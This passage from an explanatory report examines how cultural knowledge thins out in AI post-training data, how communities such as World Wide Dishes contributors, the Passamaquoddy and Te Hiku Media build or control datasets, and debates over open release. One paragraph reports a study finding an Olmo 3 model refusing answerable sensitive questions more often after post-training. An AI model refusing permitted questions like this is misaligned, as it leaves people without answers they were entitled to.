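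*SAVIER* (2026) takes a more careful approach, checking images of Vietnamese culture against sources and using the evidence to repair them. Such a system still needs a reliable source for each artefact, but one may be enough. A single accurate page about adalu with clear photographs would barely change what a large model learns in training, but it could be sufficient for a model that retrieves the page while answering a question.

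## Cultural content in fine-tuning and reasoning data

After pretraining, a model that has learned about adalu mostly continues texts, so it may respond to a question about adalu by writing more questions. Several more stages of training follow. Instruction tuning trains the model on prompts paired with good answers. Preference tuning uses comparisons between better and worse answers to the same prompt. Reasoning training uses worked solutions or rewards for correct answers, mostly in mathematics and code. These stages overlap in practice. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open model, describes an extra 100-billion-token stage straight after pretraining that already includes instruction examples and worked reasoning.

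Post-training datasets are tiny compared with a web corpus, but they have a large effect because the model trains on them last and learns from them how to respond to any prompt. In *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment*, Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025) found that a single pass through 6,000 instruction pairs and their translations into six languages lowered a Google model's scores on questions about everyday life in different countries.

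*The Culture Funnel*, a June 2026 study by Cohere Labs, argues that post-training data also contains much less about culture than pretraining data does.

### Cultural shares by dataset and domain

The researchers used a language model, Command A, to tag 5.6 million examples from ten datasets. The tags recorded each example's domain (such as law or mathematics), any place the example depended on, and the type of any cultural content. Cultural content included facts, customs, shared values, stereotypes and passing references, such as the mention of a currency. A separate program identified the language. The table shows six of the datasets.

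| Dataset | Use | Examples tagged | Cultural |
|---|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | Pretraining on web pages | 860,000 | 65% |
| Dolci Instruct | Instruction tuning | 1,510,000 | 12% |
| UltraFeedback | Preference tuning | 62,000 | 18% |
| OpenThoughts | Reasoning training | 110,000 | 0.8% |
| Aya | Instruction tuning, written by a community | 134,000 | 68% |
| ShareLM | Conversations that users donated | 2,910,000 | 24% |

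The study describes a consistent decline across successive stages, but the overall share of cultural prompts rises from Dolci to UltraFeedback. It rises because mathematics makes up 42% of the tagged Dolci prompts and only 4% of UltraFeedback's. Without mathematics, about 18% of the prompts in both datasets are cultural. In OpenThoughts, 89% of the prompts are mathematics, which has little cultural content to begin with.

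The researchers support their claim with a breakdown by domain. "General" includes recipes and lifestyle blogs. The last row, calculated from their figures, shows what each share would be if the dataset had the same mix of domains as the web sample.

| Domain | CulturaX | Dolci | UltraFeedback | OpenThoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities and arts | 88% | 49% | 36% | 26% |
| Social sciences | 87% | 39% | 32% | 22% |
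| General | 74% | 28% | 30% | 8% |
| Mathematics | 18% | 3% | 1% | 0.6% |
| All, with the web sample's mix | 65% | 26% | 23% | 11% |

With the same mix of domains, the share falls at every step. The large drop is between web pages and instruction data. It occurs in all eleven domains, so the growth of mathematics cannot fully explain it. Between Dolci and UltraFeedback, the share falls in seven domains and rises in four, including the one with recipes. The 11% for OpenThoughts is very uncertain because that dataset has only 73 prompts in humanities and arts and 852 in the general domain.

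### Problems with the comparison

Command A classified whole web pages, but only the users' prompts in the post-training datasets. Longer texts are more likely to mention something cultural. If each sentence had an independent 5% chance of doing so, 64% of 20-sentence pages would contain a cultural reference, compared with 5% of one-sentence prompts. Command A labelled each text as a whole, which should reduce this effect, but length could still explain much of the drop from CulturaX to Dolci.

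Tagging only the prompts also misses culture in the answers. "What can I cook with beans and maize?" would probably count as having no cultural content, even if the answer in the dataset were a recipe for adalu.

Other prompts count as cultural for weak reasons. Command A was instructed to treat translation requests as cultural, and it tagged 95% of them that way. One Dolci prompt asks for a heading about a knight and a "Crescent King" in Brazilian Portuguese. By the study's counts, translation requests make up about 28% of the cultural prompts in the three post-training datasets and ShareLM combined.

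The tags are also hard to check, because people often disagree about what is cultural. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Agreement between people choosing among the cultural categories ranged from 0.24 for French prompts to 0.57 for Korean ones. Agreement between Command A and the majority of those people ranged from 0.11 for traditional Chinese to 0.61 for Hindi. Agreement may be higher on the simpler question of whether a prompt is cultural at all. These people read only Aya prompts, so their labels are little help in estimating errors on web pages or mathematics problems. The labels are too uncertain to give much weight to the difference between 12% and 18%, but errors are very unlikely to explain the difference between 65% and 0.8%.

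Length is less of a problem when comparing Dolci with ShareLM, because both sets of tags describe prompts. Cultural prompts are about twice as common in ShareLM's donated conversations as in Dolci. This suggests that instruction data covers cultural subjects less than people ask about them, although people who donate their conversations may not be typical users, and translation requests may explain some of the gap.

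### More languages, more places

The web sample contains 100,000 English documents and 10,000 in each of the other languages, regardless of how much text each language has. If the languages were sampled in their natural proportions, a few large ones would dominate, and the cultural share could be higher or lower than 65%. Taking the same number of documents from each non-English language probably also raised India's count in CulturaX, because each of India's many languages could supply 10,000 documents. But this cannot explain why India also came first in Dolci.

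The researchers added each dataset's languages one at a time, from largest to smallest, to test whether more languages bring more cultural content. The number of places covered kept rising, so data in more languages covers more of the world's cultures, but the share of cultural content levelled off. Merely translating English prompts does not increase the number of places covered.

One country can also dominate the cultural examples in a language. Of the Spanish examples that Command A linked to a place, 32% were about Spain and 13% about Mexico, although Mexico has far more people. In Portuguese, 74% were about Brazil.

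How people collect the data seems to matter more than how many languages it covers. An international community wrote the Aya prompts, including one about the festival of Baisakh Purnima and the significance of visiting Lumbini. But Aya is small, so adding its tagged prompts to Dolci's would raise the cultural share only from 12% to about 17%.

### Dilution and deletion

CulturaX and OpenThoughts come from different projects and different sources, and the study did not follow the data of any single model. OpenThoughts is therefore not what remained of CulturaX after filtering, although the word "funnel" suggests that cultural material drops out from one stage to the next.

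Suppose an instruction dataset has 800 prompts, 100 of them cultural. If a developer adds 10,000 mathematics problems, the cultural share is diluted from 12.5% to 0.9%, but all 100 prompts are still there. The developer can counter this dilution by using those prompts more often or by writing new ones. A blocklist like C4's deletes the material, so someone has to collect it again to restore it. Some deletion may also have occurred when developers chose prompts for Dolci or UltraFeedback, but it cannot be detected from tags on the finished datasets.

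Dilution can still do harm, because the model gets less practice at answering cultural questions and, as in pretraining, may forget what it rarely sees. *The Culture Funnel* doesn't measure this, and the researchers say they don't know how much cultural knowledge models forget in post-training.

### Questions that models stop answering correctly

Average scores can hide forgetting, because newly correct answers offset the lost ones. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore compared each model's answers before and after training, question by question. They counted the questions that it got right before and wrong afterwards, then subtracted the losses expected from guessing:

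expected losses = (1 − a) / (k − 1) × (1 − b)

Here k is the number of options, a is the accuracy before training and b the accuracy afterwards. The first part estimates how many of the earlier correct answers were lucky guesses. If accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70%, guessing accounts for losses on 2% of the questions.

Three of the models came from the OpenThoughts project. The table gives their losses and gains as percentages of all questions, after the correction for guessing.

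| Model | Culture: lost | Culture: gained | All subjects: lost | All subjects: gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker, 7 billion parameters | 13.3 | 5.7 | 12.6 | 7.7 |
| OpenThinker2, 32 billion | 7.6 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 5.3 |
| OpenThinker3, 7 billion | 16.4 | 4.0 | 8.4 | 9.7 |

All three models lost more on culture than they gained. OpenThinker3 lost more than a third of the culture questions it had truly known by this measure. But the culture questions come from just two tasks, one on sports and one on film recommendations. The results show that reasoning training can damage knowledge unrelated to mathematics, but not what happens to knowledge of, for example, Nigerian food. Harmon and colleagues also caution that a lost answer may still be stored in the model.

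In tests with legal data, *CapTrack* (2026) found that instruction tuning caused moderate to major loss of stored knowledge in some models, while preference tuning largely preserved it. Most of the loss was in mathematics and code, so cultural knowledge is not the only kind at risk.

### Knowledge that is still there but goes unused

Han and colleagues tested everyday cultural knowledge more directly. They started with the pretrained 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. They removed the country from each question so that the model had to infer it from the language. For example, when asked in Greek for the emergency number, the model should give the one used in Greece.

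Every training method tested lowered the scores, with ordinary instruction tuning lowering them the least. The largest average drop, 3.4 percentage points, came from a method that also trained the model to prefer answers in the language of the prompt. But all the methods raised scores on academic subjects, by up to 2.3 points on average.

A model could know the Greek number and still give the American one. To test for this, Han and colleagues adjusted the model's internal activity in the direction it takes when a question names the country. This raised the instruction-tuned model's score from 46.9% to 48.1%, so some of the knowledge had survived. Models trained with the stronger methods responded less, and the team concludes that some cultural nuance was irretrievably lost. This conclusion is too strong, because knowledge can survive even if one technique fails to bring it out. Putting the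 country back into the questions would be a more direct check.

*Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) compared prompts that named the country with prompts that didn't. When GPT-4o was asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, it answered orange, but when it was asked about pumpkins in Japan, it correctly answered green. Most of the seven models tested did at least ten percentage points better in English with the country stated than in the local language without it. Part of that gap may reflect weaker skills in languages such as Bengali. The study is good evidence that models leave knowledge unused, but because it tested only one model both before and after post-training, its evidence about which stage is responsible is weak.

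Models can also refuse questions they are able to answer. Zahraei, Tur and colleagues found in *The Alignment Veto* (2025) that an Olmo 3 model refused sensitive questions about values in the Middle East and North Africa more often after each stage of post-training, while the answers it did give became no less accurate.

Together, these studies are good evidence that later training can make a model use less of its cultural knowledge, but much weaker evidence that it erases that knowledge. None of the studies tested dishes or rituals that appear on only a handful of pages.

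A developer can guard against both by mixing some of the pretraining data into the fine-tuning data. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that this kind of replay greatly reduced forgetting. A random sample of the pretraining data would contain very few pages about adalu, so the developer could include extra pages about food and festivals.

### Training with the tags

The Cohere researchers tried two ways of using their tags. They first further trained a finished model, Tiny Aya Global, on only the cultural part of a multilingual version of Dolci. Its score on NormAd, where models judge whether behaviour in a short story is acceptable in a given country, rose by only 0.2 points, while its mathematics score fell by 5. The training set had about 475,000 examples, but most were translations into 66 languages, so it may have contained only about 7,000 different prompts.

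In its second experiment, *The Culture Funnel* kept all the data and added the tags to each example's text, such as "Korea" and "Medical". It randomly left out many of the tags so that the model would not depend on them. Cohere Labs explains in its summary of the paper that this makes the cultural content more explicit without adding any. The table compares the result with the same base model trained on the same data without tags.

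| Test | Without tags | With tags |
|---|---|---|
| NormAd, social norms | 65.4 | 73.4 |
| BBQ, stereotypes | 41.3 | 47.3 |
| BLEnD, everyday cultural knowledge | 30.0 | 29.0 |
| Global MMLU, academic subjects | 44.9 | 47.2 |
| Mathematics | 55.1 | 55.1 |

Each score comes from a single run, and the largest gain depends on how the researchers asked the questions. When they told the models to reason step by step, the tagged model scored lower on NormAd than the untagged one (64.7% compared with 68.6%). Step-by-step prompting can itself lower scores on cultural questions. In *LLMs as Cultural Archives* (2026), it reduced average scores by 3.8 points on a test about Indonesia and 4.6 points on one about Arab countries.

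Of these tests, BLEnD comes closest to measuring knowledge of dishes and customs, and it is the only one on which the tags lowered the overall score. Accuracy on its English-language questions about Nigeria fell from 21.2% to 18.6%, while accuracy on those about the United States stayed at about 60%. The tags may help a model recognise that a question depends on the country, but they don't contain information such as how to cook adalu, which has to come from an example supplied by someone who knows the dish.

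## Community-made datasets and Indigenous control of recordings

World Wide Dishes collected its examples by asking people who knew the dishes, which is how adalu got into the dataset. Outsiders already have recordings of other communities' songs and speech, which they made long ago or recently copied from the web, and those communities want to decide who may use the recordings.

### How World Wide Dishes found its contributors

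Magomere and colleagues collected the dishes through a website in April and May 2024. They designed it to work on slow 2G connections, and about 62% of contributors used a phone. The organisers announced it through existing networks, including Masakhane, an African language technology group, and the community behind the Aya dataset. A leaderboard showed how many dishes each country had contributed.

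Public announcements brought in fewer dishes than the organisers had hoped. The organiser for Egypt kept posting on social media but saw little growth, so began contacting people one by one. Hall and colleagues call the people who did this outreach community ambassadors. The ambassadors ran WhatsApp groups in local languages, because contributors preferred these to mailing lists, and sometimes filled in the form for people who had trouble with it.

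The form had fields for the dish's name in a local language, its country, region and cultural group, and its ingredients. Other fields covered when people eat the dish, with which utensils and drinks, and on what special occasions. Contributors could add a recipe link and a photograph. The organisers did not decide where a dish came from or which version was authentic, because trade, migration and redrawn borders have spread many dishes across several countries.

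About 160 people contributed 765 dishes from 106 countries, with names in 131 languages. Nigeria contributed the most, and the other countries average only about six dishes each.

Magomere and colleagues call their approach "infinitely scalable", because researchers could in principle reach anyone through social networks. Hall and colleagues, many of whom worked on both papers, call such work "slow, iterative, and very hard to scale". Twelve organisers spent up to a year on the project, which favours the more cautious description.

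### Four kinds of unseen work

Hall and colleagues describe four kinds of work that are not visible in a finished dataset, one of which is building trust. A Nigerian organiser had taught free classes in the local community for more than six years, and thought this reassured people that nobody was taking advantage of them.

People also need to be able to take part in making the dataset. The university had approved a long consent form, which contributors could translate but found hard to understand. The team wrote a shorter one and explained terms such as "cookies". Organisers also held regular office hours, where people completed entries together.

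Gathering the information also took work, because contributors often had to ask relatives for it. The organiser for Egypt renewed the call around Ramadan and photographed the food their household made for iftar, the meal that breaks the fast.

Finally, somebody had to understand how the food related to the culture. In one country, people made the same dish from cassava in some regions and from maize meal in others. A form that asked only for a name and a country would not have recorded this difference.

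The project paid none of the contributors. The money transfer services PayPal and Wise did not operate in many of the places involved, and many people there had no access to digital banking. Some ambassadors approached fewer friends and relatives because they were asking them to work for free.

The project needed the right to publish every photograph under an open licence, but many contributors had uploaded pictures from the web. The organisers deleted contributions of unclear origin, which Hall and colleagues describe as "erasing bits of cultural knowledge from our dataset". Even a dataset made to fill gaps therefore left out some material, though in this case the organisers could ask for a replacement photograph.

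### Take part or stay absent

Ambassadors often persuaded people to contribute by showing them how badly image generators drew local dishes. Hall and colleagues call this a catch-22, because communities that earlier record-keepers had ignored had to either repair the record themselves or stay missing from the models.

Contributing data doesn't guarantee communities a better model. Magomere and colleagues used World Wide Dishes, a test set, to examine DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.1. Reviewers from the relevant countries found that the generators often drew American dishes poorly and did even worse on dishes from five African countries. The dataset can reveal this failure, but a developer has to decide to correct it. Hall and colleagues therefore call it misleading to tell communities that contributing data will save them from exclusion.

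They want researchers to build ways to pay people, and they want contributors to own their data. They do not conclude that communities should stop contributing. These changes would ease the dilemma, because much of the burden comes from relying on volunteers, but would not remove it. Only people who know a dish can describe it properly, and some of them have more important things to do.

### What Wikidata and a language model did not supply

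Google researchers tried to minimise this human work. In *Scaling Cultural Resources for Improving Generative Models*, Stepanyan, Verma and colleagues (2026) combined three methods to build SCALE, a list of cultural artefacts.

The researchers first extracted items for 29 countries from Wikidata, which required few resources but reproduced Wikidata's gaps. They then gave a language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, the list for each country and subject, such as Mexican festivals, and asked for 30 items that were not on it. After ten rounds, they had up to 300 new candidates per list.

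Language models can invent plausible festivals, so the team ranked the candidates by their popularity in web search and had people check the least popular 30%. Three people from the country judged each item, and one "yes" was enough to keep it. This rule protects customs that only one region knows, but it also lets in more errors. If each checker wrongly approves an invented festival 10% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of the three approves it is

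1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%

The team did not check the other 70% of candidates, and acknowledges that they may contain errors.

For the last method, the researchers chose food, clothing and festivals because databases cover these subjects poorly. They asked people in nine countries, including Ghana, India and Brazil, and gathered about 200 items per subject that the other methods had missed. Landmarks and historical events made up about 90% of all the data they collected.

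The result shows that a language model cannot replace local contributors, because it can list only items it learned from existing records or made up. The figure of two hundred depends on how many people the researchers asked and for how long, so it does not estimate how many items are missing. A "missed" dish could also have a web page that neither Wikidata nor Gemini reflected.

The researchers also used SCALE to count which countries' artefacts models mention when a prompt names no country. When asked for dishes to recommend to a chef, or about traditional festivals, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o mentioned American artefacts most and hardly mentioned any from Ghana, Indonesia or Morocco. The test didn't ask about specific countries, so the models may contain more information about these three than the results suggest.

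### The Passamaquoddy recordings of 1890

World Wide Dishes and SCALE assume that people want their artefacts in a dataset. The history of the Passamaquoddy, an Indigenous people of Maine and New Brunswick, shows why some may not.

In March 1890, the anthropologist Jesse Walter Fewkes went to Calais, Maine, to test a phonograph before an expedition to the American Southwest. Over three days he recorded songs, legends and words on 36 wax cylinders, mainly from Peter Selmore and Newell Josephs. According to the Library of Congress's *Ancestral Voices*, the 31 surviving cylinders are the oldest known ethnographic field recordings. Each cylinder held only two or three minutes, so even all 36 together contained fragments.

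The cylinders went to Harvard's Peabody Museum, which gave them to the Library of Congress in the 1970s. According to the Maine Secretary of State's *Passamaquoddy Wax Cylinder Recordings*, the Passamaquoddy did not learn about them until the 1980s. They then discovered that sacred material, including a funeral ceremony, had been open to the public for years.

The library was returning copies of such recordings to about 100 tribal communities at the time. The Passamaquoddy cassettes were barely intelligible, because wax cylinders wear down with each playing. The tribe's language specialist, David Francis, managed to transcribe four of the cylinders, according to the community's account in Mukurtu's *Passamaquoddy People*. In 2015, engineers made much clearer digital copies, and Dwayne Tomah, the tribe's youngest fluent speaker, then took on translating all the songs.

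Anderson, Hudson and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance for Indigenous Collections and Indigenous Data*, explain that the old catalogue record listed the cylinders as Fewkes's recordings and Harvard as the rights holder. It did not identify the songs as Passamaquoddy. Under copyright law, the rights usually went to the person who made a recording, not to the singers. The copyright has since expired, so in theory anyone may now use the songs without asking. A dataset builder who collects only public-domain material to respect people's rights could therefore include a funeral ceremony that the community never agreed to publish.

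### Traditional Knowledge labels

The library gave the tribe digital copies without asking for information in return. Elders listened to them and decided what to share. They agreed to release more than 70% of the recordings for public education, provided that the record included Passamaquoddy names and nobody used the songs commercially.

The tribe expressed these conditions through Traditional Knowledge labels, a system run by the non-profit Local Contexts. Each label has a fixed symbol and a text that the community can adapt. The Passamaquoddy Tribe uses three:

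- *Elihtasik* ("how it is done") asks users to credit the right people.
- *Ekehkimkewey* ("educational") marks material that people may share for teaching.
- *Ma yut monuwasiw* ("this is not sold") asks outsiders not to profit from the material.

The labels now appear in the rights field of the Library of Congress catalogue. The tribe also put the recordings in its own digital archive so that members could add transcriptions and translations at their own pace. The tribe considers itself the authority over the recordings, whoever legally owns them.

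That authority depends largely on other people's cooperation, because a label does not change copyright law. The Library of Congress tells its users that they have an ethical duty to honour restrictions on sensitive material, but a company that copies the audio may never read this. A crawler could also save a sound file without the catalogue record that carries the label. Local Contexts gives each set of labels a permanent identifier that software can look up, so a dataset builder could check for labels automatically, but nothing would alert a builder who did not check.

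Restricting access gives stronger protection because a crawler without an account cannot copy the restricted items. Washington State University's *The Passamaquoddy Reclaim Their Culture Through Digital Repatriation* describes how communities restrict access with Mukurtu, the archive software that the Passamaquoddy also use. Members of eight tribes log in to one shared website to see material specific to their own community. The Warumungu, an Aboriginal people in Australia, restrict some items by gender.

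### Te Hiku Media and Māori speech

Te Hiku Media, a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, built a speech dataset and kept control of it. RNZ, the country's public radio service, describes the broadcaster as a charity that belongs collectively to five iwi, or tribes.

By 2017, Te Hiku had digitised thousands of hours of songs, speeches and interviews with native speakers, according to The IBR's *Teaching the machines to speak*. Transcribing them by hand was too slow, so Te Hiku decided to train a computer to do it, which required recordings matched with the exact words spoken. In 2018, it asked the public to read phrases aloud, and about 2,500 people recorded roughly 300 hours in ten days. Like World Wide Dishes, Te Hiku relied on an existing relationship with the people it asked.

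Te Hiku used the data to build an automatic transcription tool and a synthetic Māori voice. It has continued this work in Papa Reo, a language technology project that the New Zealand government committed to fund for seven years from 2020. IC Magazine's *Indigenous Futures in Artificial Intelligence* reports that a speech recognition model released in 2021 was 92% accurate and outperformed those of international technology companies. If the figure refers to words, about one word in 12 was wrong. Accuracy depends heavily on the recordings used in the test, since a newsreader in a studio is easier to transcribe than an elder on an old tape.

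Te Hiku shares its work under a licence named after *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. The licence treats the organisation as a guardian of the data, not its owner, and limits use to purposes that respect Māori values and benefit Māori. An ordinary open licence, by contrast, lets anyone reuse the data for almost any purpose.

OpenAI took a different approach with Whisper, a speech recognition model that it released in September 2022. It trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, including 1,381 hours (about 0.2%) labelled as Māori, as Chandran (2023) reports in *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages*. Some of those hours may not have been Māori. OpenAI found that most of its supposed Welsh translation data was English that its software had mislabelled, much like the Dagbani pages in FineWeb-2.

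Te Hiku's staff objected in a blog post, *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023). In a passage that Willison (2023) quotes, they ask where OpenAI got its Indigenous data, who gave it access, and who gave it the right to build a model from the data and release that model openly. OpenAI has not published the audio, so outsiders cannot answer these questions.

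The complaint is that the training data includes Māori speech without permission. By the measures in most audits, including 1,381 hours of a small language would count as a success.

Te Hiku's position is an example of Indigenous data sovereignty, the principle that Indigenous peoples should govern data about their communities, lands, languages and knowledge. Peter-Lucas Jones, who leads Te Hiku, compares data to land and warns that people who lose control of their data will be "landless in the digital world, too". Anderson and colleagues write that the principle includes getting more data to Indigenous communities for their own decisions, as well as keeping some data private.

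### Missing by neglect or by choice

An artefact can be missing from a dataset through neglect, either because nobody recorded it or because a crawler or filter did not keep it. It can also be missing because its community chose to withhold it. The table shows two invented communities, each with 100 traditional songs.

| | Community A | Community B |
|---|---|---|
| Songs that people know | 100 | 100 |
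| Songs recorded | 20 | 100 |
| Recordings on the public web | 10 | 2 |
| Songs in the dataset | 2 | 2 |

Nobody has recorded most of community A's songs, and a filter has removed eight of the ten that reached the web. Community B has recorded everything but keeps 98 songs behind a login. An audit of the dataset would find two songs from each and report the same gap:

missing = neglected + withheld

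The audit measures only the total, so it cannot separate the two parts. A looser filter and a recording project would help community A, but trying to raise community B's count could mean taking songs that community B had decided to keep private.

The number of recordings a dataset should include depends on its intended use. The Passamaquoddy share most of their recordings for education but ask outsiders not to profit from them. If each cylinder counts as one recording, a school's language app could include more than 20 of the 31 with the tribe's approval. A commercial music generator should include none without further permission.

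However, refusal cannot explain most of the losses that researchers have measured in filters. The C4 blocklist and the CLIP filter removed material that a crawler had already collected from the public web, using no information about what its owners wanted. Refusal mainly affects what a crawler can reach. Developers therefore cannot excuse a biased filter by saying that some communities prefer to be left out.

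Some cases fall between neglect and choice. A community may withhold its songs only because it distrusts the companies that want them, and might share them on better terms. Hall and colleagues similarly argue that groups researchers call "hard to reach" may have good reason to avoid institutions that have exploited them. A website may also block crawlers because of a default setting that nobody chose. Auditors who want to distinguish these cases have to ask the people concerned, because only they can say which applies.

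### Open release or community control

The main argument for releasing language data openly is that it serves more people. Very few languages have an organisation like Te Hiku, with its own broadcaster, engineers and years of public funding. If each community had to build its own models, most would get none. Microsoft says it has developed a reusable method for adapting open models to languages with little data, with projects in Inuktitut, Māori, Chichewa and Swahili. These methods are much easier to apply where someone has released the language data.

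Openness also keeps data available if the organisation that collected it closes, and lets outsiders audit it. If every community adopted Te Hiku's approach, researchers would need permission from each one to audit its data.

Supporters of Indigenous control reply that the people who supply the data are often not the ones who benefit from it. Hill (2026), in *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge*, reports Amber Craig's view that handing data to technology companies takes its value away from Māori. Husband (2026), in *AI Music Scraping Sparks Fears for Indigenous Cultural Rights*, describes similar alarm among Māori, Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander musicians. Releasing a recording is also hard to undo, because a community can take it down but cannot recall every copy or remove what a model has already learned from it.

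Communities can ask for consent and still support the technology. The International Land Coalition's *A message from the Co-Chairs*, written for its Indigenous Peoples' platform, supports using AI to revive languages if communities agree to its use and own the results. Te Hiku's transcription tool is the best evidence that a community can keep control of its recordings while building a useful model, though Te Hiku is unusually well supported.

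Community control raises the question of who decides for the community. Taiuru, a Māori writer on technology, accuses Māori as well as outsiders of commercialising the language. His examples include people who coined Māori terms for phones and printers but did not share them, and an online dictionary that charged its users. He says nobody speaks out until a Māori-owned business is threatened. A guardian can therefore withhold data from members of their own community.

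Creative Commons, which writes the best-known open licences, has moved some way towards supporting community control. Its guidance with Local Contexts says that heritage should be "as open as possible and as closed as necessary", and that open access should not force communities to release what they never meant to share. The guidance recommends using Creative Commons licences alongside Traditional Knowledge labels, but the two can conflict, for instance when a licence allows any use with credit and the community uses a label to ask that only its members use the material. Anderson and colleagues recommend resolving such conflicts through discussion, but a company that relies on the licence has little reason to take part, because the licence, unlike the label, is legally binding.

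The case for openness is strongest for artefacts like adalu, a dish that people cook and describe freely, and whose makers usually complain that outsiders have never heard of it. It is weakest for a funeral ceremony, which was never meant to serve more people. Speech recordings are harder to judge because one recording of someone reading a phrase reveals no secret, but thousands of them are enough to build a product that competes with the community's own.

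### UNESCO and data commons

In 2026 UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, promoted data commons as a middle path. The GovLab's *New Commons Incubator Launches to Support Indigenous-Led Language and Cultural Data Commons* defines these as shared arrangements through which a community decides how people manage, access and use its data, and receives the benefits. A community could, for example, let schools use its recordings for free, charge companies, and exclude sacred songs.

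UNESCO, Microsoft and The GovLab, a research centre, launched the incubator in June. It offers five or six Indigenous-led teams, chosen by Indigenous experts, six months of workshops and mentoring. The teams finish with proposals for potential funders, and the incubator doesn't create any data commons itself. In the application form, the Open Data Policy Lab promises that the partners will not collect, store or use data about Indigenous communities, which addresses an obvious worry about Microsoft's involvement.

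The three organisations also held a meeting in New York in September. AIthropology Lab's *Whose Knowledge?* (2026) summarises the conclusions that UNESCO published in October, which call for Indigenous peoples to have decision-making power from the earliest stages of system design. It notes that these conclusions came from a discussion and are not binding. Communities still have much less money and bargaining power than the companies they would negotiate with.

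The incubator can also help only a few of the groups that need support before they can start, while the world's Indigenous population is more than 476 million (United Nations, 2026). The partners' broader 2025 competition for data commons attracted more than 175 submissions, and many of the applicants needed such support.

Giving every community the same rules would be a mistake. Verhulst, Harris and colleagues warn in *Navigating Indigenous Data Sovereignty in the Age of AI* that a single model of governance can become a way of imposing decisions from above. But if each community sets its own rules, a developer who wants speech in 500 languages might have to negotiate 500 agreements, and may skip the smallest communities because each agreement costs about as much as one for a large language. Common wording for the most frequent permissions would reduce that cost. The Passamaquoddy did something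 similar when they adapted standard labels instead of writing their own.
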